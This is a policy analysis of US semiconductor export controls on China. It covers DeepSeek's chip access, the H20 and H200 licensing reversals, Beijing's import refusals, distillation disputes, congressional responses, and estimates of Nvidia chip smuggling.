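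A transcript of a private talk Liang gave to investors leaked in July 2026. In it, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where memory speed often matters most. For training, he estimates that one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so the same allocation would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 of those Nvidia chips.

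Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of V4, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only the larger one. He puts demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting DeepSeek's free chat service. Huawei's chips could therefore plausibly serve most of DeepSeek's customers, as long as many of them accept the smaller model.

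Evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models is growing. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, which is much more complex than inference.

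A model from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, is better evidence. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without going back to an earlier version. Cunningham estimates that the run needed about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3, and would have taken about 33 days. Meituan said the chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham finds the account technically consistent, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can complete a large training run, but it performs well below the leading models, so it doesn't show that they can produce a model as good as the best.

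On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028, partly because it "cannot buy the compute it needs". DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

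DeepSeek also faces allegations that it used banned Nvidia chips. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, said the company had at least 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China, and some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on them. DeepSeek says it used 512 H800s, but CSIS points out that it would have a reason to hide the use of illegal chips. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's methods make sense mainly for chips with slow links, which is good evidence that it did design V3 for H800s. That doesn't rule out its using other chips for later models. Chan lists smuggling among the likely reasons why Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones.

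Which chips DeepSeek used, and how many, affects what its success implies about the restrictions. If it needed smuggled chips, the problem is enforcement, and access to Nvidia's hardware still matters a great deal. If it managed with a few thousand legal ones, even perfect enforcement would have achieved less than officials hoped.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were behind the best American ones "by several months or more". Kumar and Sahu report that the performance gap fell from more than 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026 on the most widely quoted measure, which comes from Stanford University.

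| Date | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Best US and Chinese models (Stanford) | Over 30 points | Kumar and Sahu |
| Dec 2024 | V3 passes May 2024's GPT-4o on most tests | About 7 months | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Jan 2025 | R1 matches o1 in maths | 1 month after the full o1, 4 after its preview | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Mar 2026 | Best US and Chinese models (Stanford) | 2.7% | Kumar and Sahu |
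| Apr 2026 | Best US and Chinese models overall | Several months or more | Chan |

Differences in test scores exaggerate how much the gap has closed, because no model can score above 100%. If two models improve from 60% and 90% to 96% and 99%, the gap falls from 30 points to 3, but the weaker model still makes four times as many mistakes. The delays in months avoid this problem but depend on the choice of models and tests. R1's delay was shortest in maths, which its training had targeted. These figures show that Chinese companies caught up considerably after 2023, but they don't show that the delay has kept shrinking since R1.

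The gap also varies by subject. V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive programming and came close to the leading models on software engineering, according to Kumar and Sahu, but DeepSeek acknowledged that V4 had weaker world knowledge. R1 had the same weakness on SimpleQA. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified and do worse on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

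Kumar and Sahu are right that the gap in models narrowed while the gap in chips widened, but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the American hardware advantage was not producing better models. Without that advantage, Chinese models might have been level with American ones or ahead of them. Chinese models may also owe some of their quality to American compute.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer can also use the stronger model to remove errors from its training data or to grade its own model's work. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models on R1's answers and used a model from the R1 series to help teach V3 to reason.

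American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, or training on their outputs, without permission. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. That is about one order of magnitude more, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". It is still a large amount, and a company can choose questions that teach the skills its model lacks.

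The evidence about DeepSeek's early models is weaker. Some of them often replied that they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were, which CSIS takes as strong evidence of distillation. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages it collected to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add any deliberately. Training on those pages would produce the same reply as deliberate distillation.

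Distillation makes it harder to judge the chip restrictions by the quality of Chinese models, because the stronger model's owner has already done much of the computation. Suppose an American company uses 10 million chip-hours to find out how to train a model to solve hard programming problems, and a Chinese company can learn most of the result from that model's answers with 100,000, or 1% as many. The Chinese company's model could then be nearly as good even if the restrictions had left it very short of chips. But the Chinese company would depend on the American one to make the next advance.

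Chan wants the American companies to prevent distillation, but he told Congress that it can't fully explain China's progress. He said that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies have published real advances that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek's V3 supports his view, because its design produced savings that distillation can't explain, and researchers outside China have reproduced some of its results.

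How much distillation contributes is unknown. According to CNAS, measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the borrowed answers. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. Test scores can't settle the question either, because Chinese models do best in subjects such as programming, and their developers could have achieved this by copying those skills from American models or by devoting most of their limited compute to them.

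## The H20 and H200: Washington's reversals and Beijing's refusals

Until 2025, Washington decided which Nvidia chips could go to China, and Chinese companies bought as many as they could get. Since then, the US government has blocked the H20, allowed it again and approved the much stronger H200, while the Chinese government has kept most of both chips out of the country.

### A weak processor with fast memory

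Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, after BIS had closed the gap that allowed sales of the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an H100 with fewer processor cores. It does 8-bit arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9. Both are roughly half the levels at which a chip needs a full licence. Because BIS had set no limit on memory, Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. The table compares the H20 with other chips, using their makers' specifications.

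| Chip | Arithmetic (H100e) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Time to read 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 25 milliseconds |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 30 milliseconds |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 21 milliseconds |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | 31 milliseconds |

In training and in prefill, the stage in which a model reads a question, the chip uses each number from memory for many tokens at once. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits performance, and a developer needs nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. In decode, when the model writes its answer, memory speed usually matters more, and the H20 can beat the H100. This advantage shrinks when a company answers many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic with each number it reads from memory.

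TPP greatly understates how well the H20 runs inference, because it counts only arithmetic and inference also depends on memory speed. In 2025 Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Those chips would have matched only 105,000 H100s in arithmetic but about 840,000 in memory speed. A threshold based on arithmetic can therefore hold back training while hardly limiting inference. This gap grew with the rise of reasoning models, which need much more inference, even during training.

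The threshold didn't fully prevent training either, since a company can compensate by using more chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House panel on China, cited Tencent's reported use of H20s to train a large model.

### The H20's ban and return

The H20 sold well in China until April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

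On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. The administration had insisted throughout that spring's trade talks that the H20 was not up for discussion, but on 15 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in those talks (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Washington had also required licences for chip design software that spring, and dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

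In August BIS approved sales on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that this condition may violate the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and the law governing export restrictions, which forbids BIS to charge for licences.

Moolenaar objected that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could produce, especially in memory. That was true of memory, but Huawei's 910C could do arithmetic about five times as fast as the H20. He proposed a moving limit rather than a new ban, which would let American companies sell chips just ahead of the best ones China could make in quantity.

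After Washington stopped blocking H20 sales to China, the Chinese government began to block them. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, state media called it unsafe and outdated, and officials told companies to stop buying it. Nvidia ended production, leaving chips for those 700,000 orders unfinished at a packaging company. In September, Chinese regulators also blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision.

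### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In the autumn of 2025 President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. On 8 December he approved sales of the H200, a chip from the previous generation, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has over six times the computing power of the H20.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which applies case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6 terabytes per second, so BIS seems to have chosen limits just above that chip's specifications. The lack of a memory limit in earlier rules had led to the H20. The new rule added one, but set it far above the H20's memory speed.

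The rule has several other conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China and seven other places.

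Each chip also has to enter the United States before going to China, so that the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff rather than an obvious tax on exports. This route gave Beijing a new reason for suspicion. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials feared someone might add hidden vulnerabilities to the chips while they were in the United States.

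### Licences for 880,000 chips, but few deliveries

In January 2026 Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs agents were told to stop H200 imports that same month. The permission apparently had little practical value, because the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, still had to approve each purchase.

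Nvidia restarted H200 production in March. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. One source said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and about as many from AMD. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "astonishing" and questioned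 whether there had been a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Commerce Department replied that it was following the January rule.

The licences allowed China to import at least as much compute in one batch as Huawei, its leading chip designer, could make in a year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, the same amount the licences would cover if every approved chip were an H200. But at least 225,000 of the chips were AMD's, whose MI325X is worth about 1.3 H100e, so the total is about 950,000 H100e or more. The comparison also overstates Huawei's usable compute, because its chips deliver less of their rated speed in practice.

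But China received only a small part of it. The first reports of deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each got about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

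| Stage | Chips | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers asked BIS for licences | 3.4 million | Dec 2025–May 2026 | Mathur |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | Dec 2025–May 2026 | Mathur |
| Beijing reportedly willing to admit (H200) | Under 200,000 | July 2026 | CNA |
| In storage in Hong Kong (H200) | About 600,000 | Nov 2026 | CNA |
| Reached the mainland (H200) | About 10,000 for each of several companies | Nov 2026 | CNA |

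The chips probably ended up in Hong Kong because the two governments' rules conflicted. The January rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so licensed chips had to go to China. Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, which made it one of the few places acceptable to both sides. But Hong Kong can't power 500,000 H200s, which Tom's Hardware calculates would need about 625 megawatts. All of the city's data centres together have 581 megawatts.

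Nvidia's accounts are another way to estimate deliveries. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $35,000, that is roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number BIS approved. At those prices, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

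On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not explain why. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren was probably referring to the recent licences, in which case the figure is for chips approved for sale, not chips sold.

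### The argument for keeping China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the restrictions a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep writing software for American chips, because programmers who have spent years on one system are reluctant to switch. Sales also help pay for the next generation of American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that a chip one generation behind would slow China's move to its own hardware while the United States kept the best chips for itself.

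A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that chip restrictions are having the same effect as the satellite restrictions he voted for in 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

Those figures only weakly support his case. In the first half of 2026 Washington was approving H200s and Beijing was keeping them out, so American refusals can't be the main reason Huawei gained so many customers in those months. The satellite comparison is also flawed, because foreign companies could soon build competitive satellites by themselves, but no company has yet matched Nvidia's best chips without American technology.

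Opponents of the sales replied that China would get chips it could not make itself. The Institute for Progress argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand, so each American chip would add to China's compute rather than replace a Chinese chip. It also expected Beijing to keep supporting its own chipmakers, whatever Washington did, by requiring some customers to buy from them. The institute estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

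By the institute's calculations, the H200's age would not have held China back much. Per dollar, the chip provides about 70% of the processing power of Nvidia's B300, a leading Blackwell chip, and similar memory speed. A Chinese company could therefore match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more. McGuire estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. That number looked extreme when he chose it, but sellers soon applied to BIS for licences to ship 3.4 million chips.

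Opponents of the sales have the better argument about chips, at least for the next few years. Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes, and its memory shortage would be just as severe if Nvidia had no Chinese customers. Huang's argument is stronger for software. Chinese engineers are now adapting their programs to Ascends mainly because they can't rely on getting Nvidia chips, and that work will still be useful to Huawei when memory is plentiful. Neither forecast has been properly tested, because both sides assumed that China would accept the chips.

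Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) starts from an argument by former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman that the right policy depends on whether AI is approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. If it is, a lead of a few years could become permanent, and restrictions are worth major sacrifices. If progress levels off, China will catch up anyway and American companies will have lost a large market for little benefit. Brookings thought in February 2026 that progress had levelled off, so it favoured looser rules.

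AI has advanced rapidly since then, so Brookings' own reasoning now supports tighter restrictions. The argument also leaves out a middle case, in which superintelligence never arrives but extra chips would still help China run more AI for its companies and armed forces.

### Why did Beijing refuse?

Some Americans took the refusal as a sign of confidence. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Jordamøn argues that repeated reversals had taught Chinese planners not to rely on American chips, since Washington could cut off the supply at any time. By the time Washington offered the H200, Beijing had already invested in replacements.

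Chinese companies appeared to be short of chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no licence, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. In the leaked transcript of his talk to investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but was allocated 16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. He expected the shortage to last about three years.

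McGuire thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Trump approved the H200 about four months after Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20, which fits that explanation. But if Beijing had wanted only the H200, it should have let companies buy it once Trump approved it, and it kept most H200s out for another year. It may have been holding out for something more valuable. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that China was pressing the United States to relax its restrictions on HBM, a change that would help Huawei far more than Nvidia.

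A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains the details of Beijing's policy. Officials considered making companies buy a set number of domestic chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, though they could already handle much inference. Beijing was therefore letting in foreign chips where domestic ones were weakest and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

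This policy deprives China of compute. If its companies had imported all the approved chips, they would have gained about as much compute as Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing's willingness to give that up is stronger evidence that it values independence than that its chips are good. Analysts quoted by the state-run Global Times in late November expected the end of H200 shipments to speed up the use of domestic chips for inference, but one also thought that American models could stay ahead for quite some time.

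Beijing's refusals also make the effects of the American restrictions harder to measure. From December 2025, the Chinese government caused much of the shortage of Nvidia chips on the mainland by blocking chips that Washington had approved for sale.

### A restriction with an expiry date

BIS had always justified export restrictions on national security grounds, and former officials objected when the Trump administration began trading the restrictions for concessions. They pointed out that Washington had rejected China's earlier attempts to negotiate such trades.

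The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 shows how closely trade talks and export restrictions are now connected. It extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the stakes of all listed owners are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would be covered. Without the rule, BIS has to find each subsidiary and list it by name.

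At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and China agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on 24 September Bessent announced that the two governments had extended their truce until 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. BIS then extended the suspension to the same date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no other substantive reason and did not change the rule. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect in January.

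The gap that the rule was meant to close has remained open for more than a year, and the rule's future depends on the supply of Chinese minerals. That may be a sensible exchange, since American manufacturers need rare-earth magnets for many products. But the delay gives listed Chinese companies time to buy goods through subsidiaries and prepare for the rule's return. Despite the truce, on 16 November BIS tightened the rules on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

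### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress responded to the H200 decision by trying to limit the president's discretion. On 19 December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which treated chips somewhat like weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), his draft would require the administration to notify Congress before allowing sales to hostile countries of any chip at least as capable as the H20. Congress could then block the sale.

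The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on sales of Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The White House opposed the bill, and some of Trump's supporters saw it as an attack on his authority. In late 2025 Nvidia had led a successful campaign against a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

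The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions to the bill on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The Senate's version of the annual defence act already included the bill, along with the MATCH Act. On 3 December the bill cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the final text, which Congress had yet to vote on.

Accounts of that text differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Eastland, writing three days later, describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-level chips. If Eastland is right, the ban itself would leave BIS free to license H200s. It would mainly write into law Trump's refusal to sell Blackwells, so he could not offer them in trade talks while the ban lasted.

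## Smuggled chips and the limits of enforcement

US rules have always required a licence to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and President Trump has refused to allow their sale there. But in November 2026 Bloomberg found Chinese loan filings showing that a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwells to a bank as security for a 96 million yuan loan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack's Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, traced its serial number to a sample unit it had legally sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

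Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled into China. Researchers estimate the number either from chips that went missing outside China or from the trade in banned chips inside China, where selling them is legal.

### From alleged cases to an estimate

In late 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thought that few chips were being smuggled but expected the trade to grow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 12 cases from the next two years, taken from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of that computing power.

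Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that the known schemes set a minimum for the total. But Epoch AI notes that courts have not tested most of the allegations and that some of the chips may never have reached China, so it discounts the list before adding an allowance for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Using the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 150,000.

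The total is then the amount detected divided by the share of smuggling that investigators detect:

| Share detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is close to Epoch AI's result from this method, a median of 530,000 H100e with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because there is very little evidence about the detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median rate of 25% partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It gives the upper limit for the rate as 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

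Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method it took from CNAS. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI's range for a typical seller runs from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, so this method is even less precise. It gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

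Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either method's own range because Epoch AI averages random draws from both, so a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. Averaging this way is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But both methods rely heavily on what journalists managed to find, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

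CNAS and ChinaTalk have made similar estimates. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 |

CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI give similar estimates of the number of smuggled chips, but this is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Their estimates of compute differ more, because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total compute tripled.

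Trade statistics provide a separate check on Epoch AI's median estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the manufacturer's prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of the median. The gap would represent fewer H100e if China recorded the higher prices that smugglers charge.

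Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ without any smuggling, because goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in the transit country's export statistics. But smugglers also use Malaysia's free-trade zones. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million, in October 2026. The officers linked them to a syndicate behind an attempt to move 72 more in June, and said only that the seized servers were bound for another Asian country.

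### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and then sent large numbers of them to China.

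Prosecutors say in the indictment that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, just after Washington blocked the H20. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the whole $2.5 billion. Prosecutors give a figure for China only for those weeks, though they also say that most of the servers went there.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how large it was or what the others did. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The Taiwan manager was a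 fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and has cut ties with all three.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under criminal investigation, but prosecutors have announced no charges. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

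The main evidence is a gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion with their servers, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 among its alleged smuggling cases. Those chips could have gone to China, but the gap doesn't show where they are, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

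The Blackwell rack in Shanghai is more direct evidence of chips reaching China, but not of Megaspeed's involvement. It was in a data centre with ties to Alice Huang, and the company that pledged the rack says it provides services to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the rack there. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

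US officials took a long time to act against Megaspeed. They began their inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. By then the case had become a political scandal. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned and returned as Nvidia's chief executive after news of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

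Chris McGuire argued that listing Megaspeed would have almost no effect, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker ones. For advanced chips, the listing means that BIS will by default refuse applications to supply Megaspeed.

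### Purchases by Chinese universities

Most of these cases concern commercial quantities of chips and provide little information about who uses them. The best public evidence on buyers with military links comes from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examines Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The purchases were often small items in large orders, and many sellers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

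Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, according to a longer report by C4ADS (2026), but the published examples vary in strength. A state institute under the industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence company, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment for medical AI, and C4ADS describes the university's ties to the defence industry as indirect.

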